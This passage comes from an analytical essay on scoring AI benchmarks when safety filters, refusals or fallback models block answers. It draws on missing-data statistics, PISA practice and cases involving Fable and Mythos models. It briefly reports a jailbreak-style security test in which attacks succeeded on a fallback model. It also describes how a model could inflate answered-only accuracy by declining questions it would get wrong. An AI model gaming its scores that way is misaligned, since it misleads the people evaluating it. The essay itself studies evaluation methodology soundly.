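| APEX-SWE, Observability | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% |

The overall APEX-SWE score, which is the average of the first two rows, fell from 65.5% to 54.8%. Fable 5 kept first place, but its lead over Opus 4.8 shrank from about 20 points to 9.5.

About nine-tenths of the loss came from Observability, where the model finds faults in a running system by reading its logs and measurements. The score on APEX-Agents, which covers law, banking and consulting, was almost unchanged. If the model itself had got worse, scores on these professional tasks would probably have fallen too, so the pattern supports Mercor's view that the classifier was responsible. Searching logs for the cause of a failure may also look more like security work to the classifier than building an integration does.

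Retuning can also raise scores. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the launch of Fable 5.1, quotes Anthropic's figure that the new cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests. But Anthropic had measured at least one of its launch scores with older safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, and Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" had intervened. The version of Fable 5.1 that went on sale, with the new safeguards, would probably have scored higher.

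Paddo points out that none of the benchmark's 66 tasks is about cybersecurity; they cover subjects such as physics simulation, formal proofs and computational biology. He also calls the 5.1-point gap real because each score has a standard error of about 2 points. That is a little too confident. If the two errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Anthropic's explanation is better evidence than the scores alone.

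The same launch seems to have used two scoring rules. According to paddo, Opus 4.8 took over the blocked tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0. On OSWorld and AutomationBench, Anthropic gave Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 a zero wherever the safeguards intervened. Anyone comparing Fable with Mythos across the three tests would therefore be using Fable scores that include Opus 4.8's work on the first test and count blocks as zeros on the other two.

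Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again presented one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. An evaluator with access to both could run them on the same tasks and measure how much the safeguards lower scores.

Artificial Analysis kept its blended approach for the new version. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the model as "Max, Default Fallback", a useful label because readers can see from it that another model may have written some of the answers. Fable 5.2 ranks first of 74 models with a score of 65. This score isn't comparable with Fable 5's 64.9 in June, because the index had ten tests then and has nine now, several of them new.

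### Whose score is it?

The best argument for a blended score is that it describes what customers get. Thezvi argues that if a benchmark question goes to Opus 4.8, the result should count, because that is what the model can do "as presented". On this view, nobody should expect Fable's score to match Mythos's, since the public can't use Mythos. A strict score would understate the product, because it records a zero where someone using Anthropic's apps gets an answer from Opus.

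A blended score works well for the apps, where the switch is automatic. It works less well for the API, where developers who haven't turned fallback on get a refusal, and those who have can choose different second models. For the API, the score applies to developers who use the same settings as the evaluator.

The main objection is that a blended score credits one model with another's answers. On a leaderboard, Opus 4.8's answers then count toward both its own score and Fable 5's. Blended scores also make versions harder to compare. Vals AI used Opus 4.8 as the fallback for Fable 5, but Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 for Fable 5.1, so part of any improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 could come from Opus 5.

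Fable can also be blamed for Opus's failures. In an Anthropic security test of Fable 5.1 described by paddo, attackers tried to trick the model into following harmful instructions, and the safeguard classifiers sent 64% of requests to a fallback model. All the successful attacks were on the fallback, and none were among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks sent to the fallback, because the classifiers had presumably picked out the most dangerous-looking requests. Customers would be exposed to the successful attacks whichever model answered, which is a good reason to count them in a test of the product.

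Thezvi defends the blended score but would also like to see separate results for Fable and Mythos and the percentage of tasks that hit a safeguard. That percentage is easy to publish and often shows whether the objection matters, because a fallback can't add more to a score than the share of tasks it was involved in. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Opus was involved in 8.6% of Fable 5.1's tasks, so if Fable 5.1 leads another model by 9 points there, it would still be ahead with every assisted task counted as a failure. On SRE Bench, Opus was involved in 74% of tasks and Fable 5.1 scored 22.9%, so any lead it has is at most 22.9 points, which is too small to rule out that the lead came from Opus.

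## Are the blocked questions like the answered ones?

An evaluator who leaves blocked questions out of a score is also assuming results for them, though less visibly than one who uses a fallback. Birch, the invented model with 60 right answers, 20 wrong and 20 blocked, has an answered-only accuracy of 75%. Using that figure to estimate what Birch can do on all 100 questions means assuming it could get 15 of the 20 blocked ones right.

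Let a be the model's accuracy on the questions it answered, and b the accuracy it would have had on the blocked ones. With B of N questions blocked, its score without the filter would be (1 − B/N) × a + (B/N) × b, so answered-only accuracy is too high by

(B/N) × (a − b)

If the model would have done better on the blocked questions than on the rest, answered-only accuracy is too low. A filter that blocks 1% of a test can't cause an error of more than one point in either direction. A filter that blocks 20% causes an error of nine points if the model gets 75% of the answered questions right and would have got 30% of the blocked ones right. The evaluator knows the share of questions blocked and the accuracy on the answered ones, but not how the model would have done on the blocked ones.

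### Three ways for answers to go missing

Statisticians have studied this problem for decades. Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) shows when an analyst can safely ignore the process that made some data go missing. Textbooks now distinguish three cases, which van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates with a faulty weighing scale.

Data are missing completely at random if every item has the same chance of being lost, as when a weighing scale's batteries run out. A filter can come close to this. OpenAI may cut off an account after too much suspicious-looking traffic, and if the evaluator has shuffled the questions, those left unanswered are roughly a random sample of the test.

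The second case is confusingly called "missing at random". The chance of losing an item differs between groups that the analyst can identify, but is the same for every item within a group. Van Buuren's scale loses more readings on a soft surface than on a hard one, and the analyst knows which surface it was on. A filter fits this case if it blocks half the biology questions and none of the history questions, and whether it blocks a given biology question is unrelated to whether the model would have answered it correctly.

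Data are missing not at random if the chance of losing an item depends on the missing value itself, even within those groups. For example, the scale might fail more often with heavy objects. In toxicology, a filter on finished answers could make the model look worse than it is by blocking accurate, detailed answers and letting vague or mistaken ones through. An input filter could make the model look better than it is if it blocked questions full of laboratory detail and those were also the hardest.

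Answered-only accuracy is a fair estimate in the first case, and the evaluator can correct it in the second. In the third, it might be about right, but only if the errors happen to cancel.

### A test in two subjects

Suppose Birch's test has 60 history questions and 40 biology questions, and all the blocks are in biology:

| Subject | Questions | Blocked | Right | Accuracy on answered questions |
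| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History | 60 | 0 | 54 | 90% |
| Biology | 40 | 20 | 6 | 30% |

Biology makes up 40% of the test but only a quarter of the questions Birch answered, so the answered-only score of 75% leans too heavily on history, its better subject. The evaluator can correct this by giving each subject its original weight:

0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 30% = 66%

Each answered biology question now counts twice, once for itself and once for a blocked question. *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) gives the general version of this weighting, which works for any number of groups and is correct if the data are missing at random within each group.

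Whether 66% is right depends on the 20 blocked questions. Here are three possibilities:

| Blocked questions Birch would have got right | Score without the filter | Strict | Answered-only | Reweighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 of 20, the same rate as the rest of biology | 66% | 60% | 75% | 66% |
| 2 of 20 | 62% | 60% | 75% | 66% |
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 60% | 75% | 66% |

Reweighting gives exactly the right score in the first row. In the second, where the filter blocked the harder biology questions, reweighting removes most of the error but leaves the score four points too high, and strict accuracy is closer to the right score. In the third, reweighting makes the error larger. The third row is plausible because a filter that reacts to the names of famous poisons could block a lot of easy textbook questions.

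The evaluator sees the same results in all three rows. Manski calls the assumption behind reweighting "non-refutable", meaning that no observed answers could show it to be false.

Reweighting also needs enough answers in every group. If the filter had let through only two biology questions, each would have counted for 20 points of the final score. If it had blocked all 40, there would have been no biology answers to reweight. LatchBio was in roughly this position with Fable 5.1 and pathogens. Splitting biology into narrower topics, such as genetics and toxicology, makes it more plausible that the blocked questions resemble the answered ones in the same group, but it leaves fewer answers in each group.

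Other models' results can provide some evidence of how hard the blocked questions are. Alder, the invented model with no blocks, got 64 of the 100 questions right. Suppose that was 52 of the history questions, 10 of the 20 biology questions that Birch answered, and only 2 of the 20 that Birch's filter blocked. The blocked questions were evidently much harder for Alder than the other biology questions. If Birch's accuracy fell by the same proportion, from 30% to 6%, it would get about one of the blocked questions right and score 61% overall, below Alder's 64%.

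Akter and colleagues' translation results allow the same check, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse in the languages where Gemini Pro was often blocked. The check takes little extra work because the evaluator already has the other models' answers. It assumes that the same questions are hard for both models, which is less likely to be true if one has had special training in the blocked subject.

### When the filter blocks what the study is measuring

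The third case is most likely when a study measures something close to what the filter screens for. For *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) set up test accounts in France, Italy and Sweden that posed as users aged 13, 16, 19 and 40. They collected 36,971 videos and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label a sample of them as harmful or not, mainly from eight still frames, the caption and a transcript.

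Google's filter blocked 64 of about 5,300 videos, or 1.2%. Saffari and Pierri could assign 23 of the 64 to a type of content because the test account had found them by searching for a keyword. Block rates were about 4.8% for nudity, 2.6% for sexually suggestive content, 0.7% for shocking content, 0.5% for disordered eating, and zero or close to zero for gambling, drugs and dangerous challenges. Saffari and Pierri conclude that their figures are too low for the kinds of content they set out to measure.

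They also calculated how much this could matter, by counting every blocked or unreadable result (1.8% of the sample) first as harmless and then as harmful:

| Country | Reported share of harmful videos | If all missing results were harmless | If all were harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | 27.0% | 26.5% | 28.4% |
| Italy | 35.5% | 35.0% | 36.5% |
| Sweden | 28.0% | 27.5% | 29.5% |

Italy comes first whatever the missing videos contained. The order of France and Sweden is less certain, because their ranges overlap.

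The videos the filter blocked don't match the ones the researchers considered harmful very closely. Italy had the most harmful videos but the fewest blocks. Across two rounds of labelling, one with still frames and one with the full video, the filter blocked 22 Italian items, compared with 57 French and 42 Swedish ones. So it isn't safe to assume that nearly all the blocked videos were harmful and that the true figures are therefore close to the last column.

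As in CRADLE Bench, the blocks were concentrated in a few categories. The effect here is modest, since more than 95% of the search results got through even for nudity. The category rates are also based on only 23 blocks.

### Refusals that fall unevenly on two groups

Missing replies can distort results much more when a study compares groups and one group loses more replies than the other. Kashif and colleagues gave three small models mental health prompts in which half of the people were American and half were North Korean. Only Llama 3.1 refused any. In the first set, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In the second, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans.

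Studies of bias often discard refusals before scoring. In the second set, that would leave 27 of Llama's replies about Americans and 2 about North Koreans. Any statement about how Llama writes about North Koreans would then rest on two replies, and the data would no longer show the most obvious difference in treatment, which is that Llama usually refused to write about North Koreans.

Kashif and colleagues put the refusals back in and scored everything with seven tools: two word lists, a trained classifier and four judge models. This didn't recover the difference. On Bias-Lexicon, one of the word lists, the ratio of the average bias score for replies about North Koreans to that for replies about Americans fell from 2.16 without the refusals to 1.95 with them. For the Mistral judge, the ratio of replies flagged as biased fell from 4.96 to 3.78. A short, polite refusal contains nothing that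 these tools score as bias, so the group that Llama refused more often looked better treated.

The other word list, HurtLex, seemed to pick up the difference only because of the word "can", which raised its ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. HurtLex is a list of hateful words that happens to include "can", and the program had split "can't" into "can" and "t". When the team deleted that entry, the ratio fell to 0.77.

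A better tool of the same kind wouldn't help, because each one assesses one reply at a time, and the unequal treatment shows up only when someone compares refusal rates across groups. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the bias found in the replies. Their evidence comes from one small model, and they note that questions about North Korea may trigger caution about sanctions rather than prejudice. But the same problem would arise with any model that refused one group more often.

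Ostrow and Lopez (2025) give a more reassuring example in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*. They asked GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 2 how society views seven groups, including gay men, bisexual people and nonbinary people, on scales of warmth and competence. In pilot runs, Gemini refused about a third of the prompts. They reported "little difference in output for unblocked prompts", so they turned Google's safety settings off for the main experiments.

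This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because Ostrow and Lopez give no figures and their sentence can mean two things. It could mean that prompts the filter had blocked gave similar output once it was off, in which case the blocked prompts did resemble the answered ones. Or it could mean only that prompts which passed the filter gave the same output with the settings on or off. In that case the filter didn't alter the answers it let through, and we learn nothing about the prompts it blocked.

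Their analysis of the remaining refusals is more useful. Refusal rates varied more by type of prompt than by group of people. In the writing tasks, for example, refusals occurred when the prompt asked for a story about or description of a character from one of the groups. If a model refuses a prompt about equally often for every group, the comparison between groups may still be valid even if many replies are missing.

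Refusals also affected the study's design. Human participants could choose negative words such as "cold" in one task, but the models generally refused to use them, so Ostrow and Lopez left those words out of the models' version. A table of refusal rates wouldn't show this, because the words were removed before the final test.

If the provider allows it, researchers can turn off the filter and rerun the blocked questions to test directly whether they resemble the answered ones. They could help others by publishing separate scores for the two groups.

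### How much can we know without any assumptions?

The calculation that Saffari and Pierri used for TikTok is standard in economics. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has developed it since 1989 as part of partial identification, the study of what researchers can conclude from data that don't determine a single number.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, starts from the same equation that opens this section. Its only unknown is the score on the missing items, which for accuracy must lie between 0 and 1. Setting that score to 0 and then to 1 gives the lowest and highest possible overall scores, and the difference between them equals the share of items that are missing.

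The method works for any measure with a lowest and highest possible score for each question. On the AA-Omniscience index, each blocked question could raise or lower the total by a point. Birch's index of 40 therefore becomes a range of 20 to 60, twice as wide as its range for accuracy.

Some measures have no upper limit, such as the time a model takes to finish a task. If some tasks are blocked, the average time could be almost anything, because a single blocked task might have taken a week. The median is safer because its range is limited. With 20% of tasks blocked, the median over all tasks must lie between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the recorded times, however long the blocked tasks would have taken.

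A longer test doesn't narrow the range. If Birch were given 1,000 questions of the same kind instead of 100, its score would have less random variation, but the filter would still block about a fifth of the questions and the range would still be about 20 points wide. An ordinary confidence interval around an answered-only score is therefore misleading, because it narrows as the test gets longer even if the score is converging on the wrong number.

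Critics usually complain that such ranges are too wide. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case approach for surveys in 1954, but by 1977 he thought the resulting figures were too large to be useful. Manski replies that when the range is wide, researchers should accept a weaker conclusion than they would like. He also thinks the usual alternative, assuming that data are missing at random, is rarely credible outside a well-run randomised experiment.

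Both have a point. The TikTok ranges are less than about two points wide, which is narrow enough to tell which country comes first, but Fable 5's range on GlobeBench covers 80 points, so we can conclude very little from it. Someone who still has to choose a model may reasonably want a best guess as well as the range.

There are options between assuming nothing and assuming that the data are missing at random. An evaluator might assume only that the blocked biology questions were no easier for Birch than the answered ones. Birch would then get at most 30% of the blocked questions right, which narrows its range from 60–80% to 60–66%. Stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions, but people have less reason to believe them, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

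Another option is to combine several ranges. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose patients' survival rates are known only as ranges because some data are missing: 40% to 70%, 20% to 60%, and 50% to 100%. If we assume the true rate is the same for all three, it must be between 50% and 60%, where the ranges overlap.

An evaluator could do this with two wordings of the same test. Suppose Birch's range is 60% to 80% on the original questions, and 52% to 72% on a reworded version that triggers blocks on different questions. If rewording doesn't affect how well Birch would do without a filter, its score without one must be between 60% and 72%, where the ranges overlap. Results can contradict this assumption, unlike the one behind reweighting. If the second range had been 35% to 55%, the two wouldn't overlap, and the evaluator would know that the rewording had changed the difficulty or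 that chance had played a large part.

### Comparing models on the questions they all answered

Evaluators often compare models only on the questions that every model answered, so that no model gets an easier set than another. Scored this way, Alder leads Birch by 62 right answers to 60.

But the set of questions that every model answered depends on which models are compared. Suppose the evaluator adds a third invented model, Cedar, whose filter blocks all 40 biology questions. The questions that all three answered are now the 60 history questions. Birch got 54 of those right (90%) and Alder got 52 (87%), so Birch is now ahead. Cedar's filter alone reversed their order, since Alder and Birch haven't changed and Cedar's own answers don't affect their scores.

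One heavily filtered model can also leave very few questions that every model answered. A comparison of all 25 models in EnigmaForge could use at most the 14 puzzles that Fable 5.1 answered. With many models, even light filtering adds up if the blocks fall on different questions. If 20 models each lost a random 10% of a test, only about 12% of the questions would be left for all 20, compared with 90% if their filters all blocked the same questions.

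Comparing the models in pairs loses fewer questions. Saffari and Pierri measured how often their candidate models agreed with one another by comparing each pair on the videos that both had labelled. But each pair has its own set of questions, so the results may not form a ranking. Alder could beat Birch, Birch could beat Cedar, and Cedar could beat Alder.

A simple compromise is to build the common set from models with few blocks and compare each heavily filtered model with the others separately. Even then, the result only shows which model is better on questions that pass the filters. That may be enough for someone who wants help with history, but a biologist would learn very little from it.

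### What exam boards do about skipped questions

Exam boards have had to score blank answers for much longer than AI evaluators have. The largest body of research concerns tests such as PISA, in which the OECD compares 15-year-olds across countries. The OECD's *PISA 2015 Technical Report* (2017) distinguishes two kinds of blank. A question is "omitted" if the student left it blank but answered a later one in the same block of questions, and "not reached" if the student answered neither it nor any later question in the block.

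The distinction matters because omitted and unreached questions probably have different causes. Students who omit a question have usually had the chance to read it and may have found it too hard, while those who never reached it may have run out of time. In its statistics on individual questions, the OECD counts an omission as zero and leaves out the students who didn't reach the question.

One mathematics question in the report, about population pyramids, shows how much the treatment of omissions can affect scores. In the example country, 620 students answered it and 227 omitted it. The average score was 45.6% with omissions counted as zero, and would have been 62.3% without them. Students who omitted the question averaged 2.33 points on the whole block, compared with 2.88 for those who got it wrong. For this question, then, counting an omission as a wrong answer seems fair or even slightly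 generous.

Before 2015, when PISA estimated students' ability, it counted questions they hadn't reached as wrong. Since 2015 it has treated them as questions the student was never given. FFT Education Datalab's *Is PISA fundamentally flawed because of the scaling methodology used* (2019) describes a reanalysis of the 2015 results that tried several scoring changes, including this one, and found that almost all of them made very little difference.

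One likely reason is that blanks are fairly rare in these tests. Dai (2021) reports that fourth graders left an average of 2.65% of multiple-choice answers blank on the 2013 American national mathematics test, though 38% left one written-answer question blank. Filter blocks can be far more common, as they were on GlobeBench.

Researchers have also built statistical models that estimate both a student's ability and their tendency to leave questions blank, and allow the two to be related. If weaker students skip more questions, a blank counts as evidence of lower ability but not as proof that the student would have answered incorrectly. *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items* (Guo and Xu, 2019) handles skipped questions separately from those the student never reached, and applies its model to PISA data.

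The link between students' ability and whether they answer a question can vary within one test. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) examined a test with sections on mathematics, logic and verbal comprehension. For a set of questions mostly in mathematics, whether students answered depended significantly on their ability, so penalizing blanks was reasonable there. The link was weak in the other sections.

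Specialists still disagree about how to handle missing answers. Robitzsch disputes the claim that a missing answer should never count as wrong in *Still Nonignorable Consequences of (Partially) Ignoring Missing Item Responses in Large-scale Assessment*. A simulation study, *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, compared three approaches to omitted questions: counting them as wrong, ignoring them, and modelling the tendency to skip. Each was biased under some conditions, and counting omitted questions as wrong worked only in very specific circumstances.

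### A filter is not a student

All these methods assume that the student chose to skip the question, or at least worked too slowly to finish. We can therefore learn something about the student from a blank, as the population pyramids question shows. When a filter blocks a question before it reaches the model, we learn about the question and the filter but nothing about what the model knows.

Statistical models of skipping would also work poorly on a typical AI leaderboard. They estimate how skipping relates to ability using data from thousands of students, each with their own habits. A leaderboard may have 20 AI models from a handful of companies, and how often a model gets blocked depends largely on company policy. On GlobeBench, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8 had no blocks, while four newer Claude models had thousands. A statistical model fitted to results like these could associate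 blocks with high ability and raise an AI model's estimated score for being blocked, even though the blocks came from a decision to put stricter filters on newer models.

Some AI non-answers resemble unanswered exam questions more closely. A model-written refusal can be like a question the test-taker skipped, since the model has processed the question and may be refusing partly because it can't answer. A reply that hits the length limit is like a question the test-taker didn't reach. An evaluator can check whether models that refuse or hit the limit also do worse on similar questions that they finish.

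AI evaluators also have an advantage over exam boards, which can't find out what a student would have written on a page left blank in 2015. Evaluators can often still get a model's answer to a blocked question. They may be able to turn off an adjustable filter, get vetted access to a less restricted version, or ask the provider to run the blocked questions internally. Answers to even a random sample of 50 blocked questions would give a direct estimate of b, the only unknown in the formula.

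## Should a blocked answer count as wrong?

Suppose a provider did run the blocked questions internally, and Birch, the invented model with 60 right answers, 20 wrong and 20 blocked, got 15 of the blocked questions right. Customers got correct answers to 60 of the 100 questions, but the model could have answered 75 correctly without its filter. Both figures are accurate, so more data won't settle which one goes on the leaderboard, and someone still has to decide.

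In tests of ordinary ability, every question has a right answer, and the designers want the model to answer all of them. They never want a block, but they disagree about whether to count one as a failure.

### The customer got no answer

The simplest argument for scoring a block as zero is that someone asked a question and received nothing. Saban and colleagues gave this reason for counting blocks as failures on GlobeBench, where a simulator that returns nothing is no use for training. Xun and colleagues argue similarly for their Japanese medical exams. They write that such a benchmark "measures answer correctness rather than selective abstention", so a model that gives no usable answer hasn't given a correct one.

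This argument applies whatever caused the block. The evaluator doesn't have to separate refusals from filters or guess whether the model would have answered correctly, and every model is scored on the same full set of questions.

But a wrong answer can be worse for the customer than a missing one. A nurse who gets a refusal to a question about a dose knows to look it up, while a nurse who gets the wrong dose may use it. Alder, the invented model that has no filter, gets 64 questions right and 36 wrong. If a right answer earns one point, a blocked question earns zero, and a wrong answer loses c points, Birch scores 60 − 20c and Alder scores 64 − 36c. Birch is therefore the better choice when c is above 0.25, meaning that a wrong answer does more than a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. Strict accuracy sets c to zero, which puts Alder first.

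The answer a customer receives also depends on their software and settings. LatchBio saw Fable 5.1 refuse three times as often in one agent program as in another on the same benchmark, and a customer who has turned on a fallback gets an answer from a second model after a refusal. A strict score, which counts blocked answers as wrong, describes what customers receive if they ask this kind of question with the evaluator's software and settings.

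Every model faces the same questions only if "model" means the model together with its filters. When an input filter stops a question, the service has received it but the model hasn't. Eisner says in *EnigmaForge* that Fable 5.1's filter "is blocking the input text, not the capability".

### Raising a score by declining hard questions

Xun and colleagues' other reason is that a model could otherwise improve its score by declining difficult questions. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right. Its developer then trains it to decline when it is likely to be wrong, and on the next run it declines 30 of the 40 questions it failed before. It now gets 60 right and 10 wrong. Its answered-only accuracy rises from 60% to 85.7% (60/70), although it gets no more questions right and its strict accuracy stays at 60%.

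School tests have the same problem with questions students leave blank. In *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, Robitzsch (2021) objects to scoring methods that ignore blanks or attribute them to a general tendency to skip questions. One of his reasons is that a country could raise its PISA results by telling students to skip any question they can't answer.

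The trick depends on declining the right questions, though. Suppose 30 of the 100 answers are missing for any reason, and vary how many of those 30 the model would have got right:

| Missing answers that would have been right | Answered-only accuracy | Strict accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 30 | 85.7% | 60% |
| 9 of 30 | 72.9% | 51% |
| 18 of 30 | 60.0% | 42% |
| 24 of 30 | 51.4% | 36% |

Suppose a model would answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a filter blocks 30 of them regardless of difficulty. The model would have got about 18 of the blocked questions right and 12 wrong, so its accuracy on the remaining questions stays at about 60%. Excluding the blocked questions therefore doesn't inflate its score, but counting them as wrong lowers it by about 18 points. If the filter mostly blocks easy questions, the model's score falls under either method.

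Robitzsch's simulations of school tests similarly showed that counting blanks as wrong gave accurate results when the only students who skipped a question were those who would have got it wrong, while methods that ignored blanks were biased. But when skipping was unrelated to whether the student knew the answer, counting blanks as wrong was the biased method.

Real students seem to skip questions both because they don't know the answer and because some tend to skip more in general. In the 2018 PISA mathematics data, a model that allowed for both fitted best in 44 of 45 countries. Of the two simpler models, counting blanks as wrong fitted better than a general tendency to skip in 35 countries. Not knowing the answer affected skipping much more when students had to write an answer than when they could pick one from a list.

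An input filter has even less to do with what the model knows, since it checks only the question. It can still raise a score by blocking a hard subject, even if it can't recognise individual hard questions. If a provider's model were weak at chemistry, a broad chemistry filter would raise its answered-only accuracy. A filter on finished answers could in principle block the doubtful ones, since it checks what the model wrote.

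None of the published cases involves a filter on a subject the model is weak in. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, for example, cover one of its model's strong subjects. A chemistry filter would also annoy every customer who needed help with chemistry.

The gaming argument is strong for refusals that a model writes but weak for most filters. Evaluators can't inspect the filters, which is a reason for some caution, but publishing coverage solves most of the problem. A rise in score from 60% to 85.7% looks much less impressive when readers can see that coverage fell from 100% to 70%.

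### What readers take a zero to mean

Most people read a benchmark score as a measure of what a model knows or can do, so they take a zero for a blocked question to mean that the model failed it, even though nobody observed it fail. Eisner therefore treats the scores of heavily blocked models as lower bounds, and calls the effect of filters on a leaderboard "a systematic bias with a direction".

Strict accuracy only counts the correct answers received and doesn't describe the rest, as people who defend scoring blocked answers as zero can point out. But leaderboards rank models by strict accuracy, and few people would guess from Fable 5's 94th place on GPQA Diamond how well it did on the questions it answered.

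Evaluators don't record a zero when a provider's policy stops a whole test. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5 because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to hand over its private questions. It published no verified score, and nobody would suggest it should have published 0%. The foundation chose not to send its questions, whereas a blocked customer did send one. But in both cases, a company policy kept the question from the model, and the evaluator learned nothing about how well the model would have done.

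Another objection to scoring a blocked answer as zero is that the filter is a separate product. A provider can change it overnight without changing the model, as in Mercor's two tests of Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* accepts that any score taken with the classifiers on is a "moving target". It adds that a score taken without them describes a version of Fable 5 the public can't use, so switching the filters off doesn't give buyers a better number. The moving-target problem is easier to manage, because providers also update hosted models and scores for them need a date anyway.

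Strict scoring also favours open-weight models, which an evaluator can run without an external filter. On GlobeBench, the 12 closed models gave no usable answer on 19.33% of their attempts, almost entirely because of the Claude blocks, while six general-purpose open-weight models failed to give one only once in 9,792 attempts. Saban and colleagues report average success of 23.5% for the closed models and 15.3% for the open ones, a gap of about 8 points. Excluding the four Claude models that had blocks widens the gap to about 11 points, and excluding only the missing answers widens it to about 14. The published averages therefore understate how far the open models are behind.

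The open models' advantage is real for someone choosing a model to install, who may not care why one model answers and another doesn't. But open weights guarantee that advantage only for people who run the model themselves. Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3 but filters requests on its own service, so the same model could have two strict scores depending on who runs it.

### Leaving blocked questions out

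An evaluator who leaves out blocked questions avoids marking a model wrong without seeing its answer, but each model is then scored on a different set of questions.

Some GlobeBench tasks end in an error message that the model has to predict. Fable 5.1 answered 81 of these tasks and got 80 right (98.8%), while Opus 5.5 answered 94 and got 91 right (96.8%). Fable 5.1's percentage is slightly higher, but Opus 5.5 answered at least 13 tasks that Fable 5.1 didn't. If all three of Opus 5.5's mistakes were on those tasks, it made no mistakes on the tasks that both models answered.

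PISA can leave out questions that students don't reach because its statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and accounts for it when estimating a student's ability. A plain percentage doesn't adjust for difficulty. Even with that adjustment, leaving out blocked questions would still depend on their being similar to the answered ones in other ways.

Leaving blocks out of the score can also mislead customers. Fable 5.1 answered 7 of the 100 tasks in LatchBio's TxBench-PP. If it had got all seven right, its answered-only accuracy would have been 100%, even though the other 93 tasks ended in refusals.

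### Is the test measuring the model or the service?

Either rule can produce an accurate score that people then use for the wrong purpose. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the thing the benchmark is meant to measure. Its review of 445 language model benchmarks found that 78% defined what they were measuring, but only 53% offered evidence that they had measured it.

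One of their recommendations is to measure "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". For example, when a benchmark demands answers in a strict format, a model may know the answer but lose the point for getting the format wrong. They suggest testing the format skill separately and allowing retries.

A model can score on a toxicology question only if it knows some toxicology and the question gets past the content filter. The filter interferes with a test of toxicology knowledge, but it is part of what evaluators need to measure if they are testing how useful a service is to toxicologists. Bean and colleagues advise evaluators to measure each part separately when the thing being tested has several parts, which supports reporting a separate figure for blocks in either case.

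Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, make the dependence on purpose more exact. They follow an approach in which validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a score, not to the test itself. A score supports a conclusion only in combination with certain assumptions, which the evaluator should write down and check. Here are some conclusions that people might draw from Birch's results:

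| Score used | Conclusion | What also has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict, 60% | Customers get a right answer to about 60% of questions like these | They use the evaluator's settings, and the filter hasn't changed |
| Strict, 60% | The model can answer about 60% of questions like these | It would have got all 20 blocked questions wrong |
| Answered-only, 75% | The model can answer about 75% of questions like these | It would have got about 15 of the 20 right |
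| Answered-only, 75% | Customers get a right answer to about 75% of questions like these | The filter blocks almost none of their questions |

The same 60% is reasonable evidence about the service but poor evidence about the model, because a model that got three-quarters of the other questions right is unlikely to have got all 20 blocked ones wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka's last step is to narrow the conclusion until the evidence supports it. Here, the narrower conclusion is that the model can answer at least 60% of the questions, which is Eisner's lower bound.

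Specialists in school testing have the same disagreement. Robitzsch describes an article in *Science* in which Steffi Pohl, Esther Ulitzsch and Matthias von Davier argue that current PISA scores mix students' ability with their test-taking behaviour, such as how fast they work and how many questions they skip, and that this makes country comparisons unfair. They want to separate the two. Robitzsch thinks a measure of ability alone would be less valid, because students and countries could manipulate it.

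The choice can change a country's ranking. Irish students left relatively few answers blank in 2018. Ireland ranked 15th of the 45 countries when blanks counted as wrong, and as low as 23rd under the other methods Robitzsch compared.

Robitzsch (2022), in *Exploring the Multiverse of Analytical Decisions in Scaling Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, notes that some specialists regard the treatment of blanks as a decision about scoring rather than an empirical question. Birch is a similar case, because its evaluator knew how the model would have done on every blocked question and still had to choose between scores of 60% and 75%.

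Artificial Analysis measures something close to the service people use, rather than the model alone. It ran Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's default fallback and reported that other models wrote about 4% of the output behind the score (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) argues that safety evaluations should cover the products people use as well as the API, including how consistently they respond and whether their safety mechanisms hold. It also recommends documenting abstentions explicitly and criticises evaluations that focus narrowly on accuracy. An evaluator who cares mainly about the service may therefore still want blocks reported separately from accuracy.

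### One rule for buyers and another for researchers?

Buyers usually want to know what the service delivers, while researchers often want to know what the model can do. If the dispute is about purpose, a benchmark could count blocks as wrong for buyers and report them separately for researchers. This compromise would work in many cases but not all, because neither group has a single purpose.

Take four organisations that are thinking of buying Fable 5.1:

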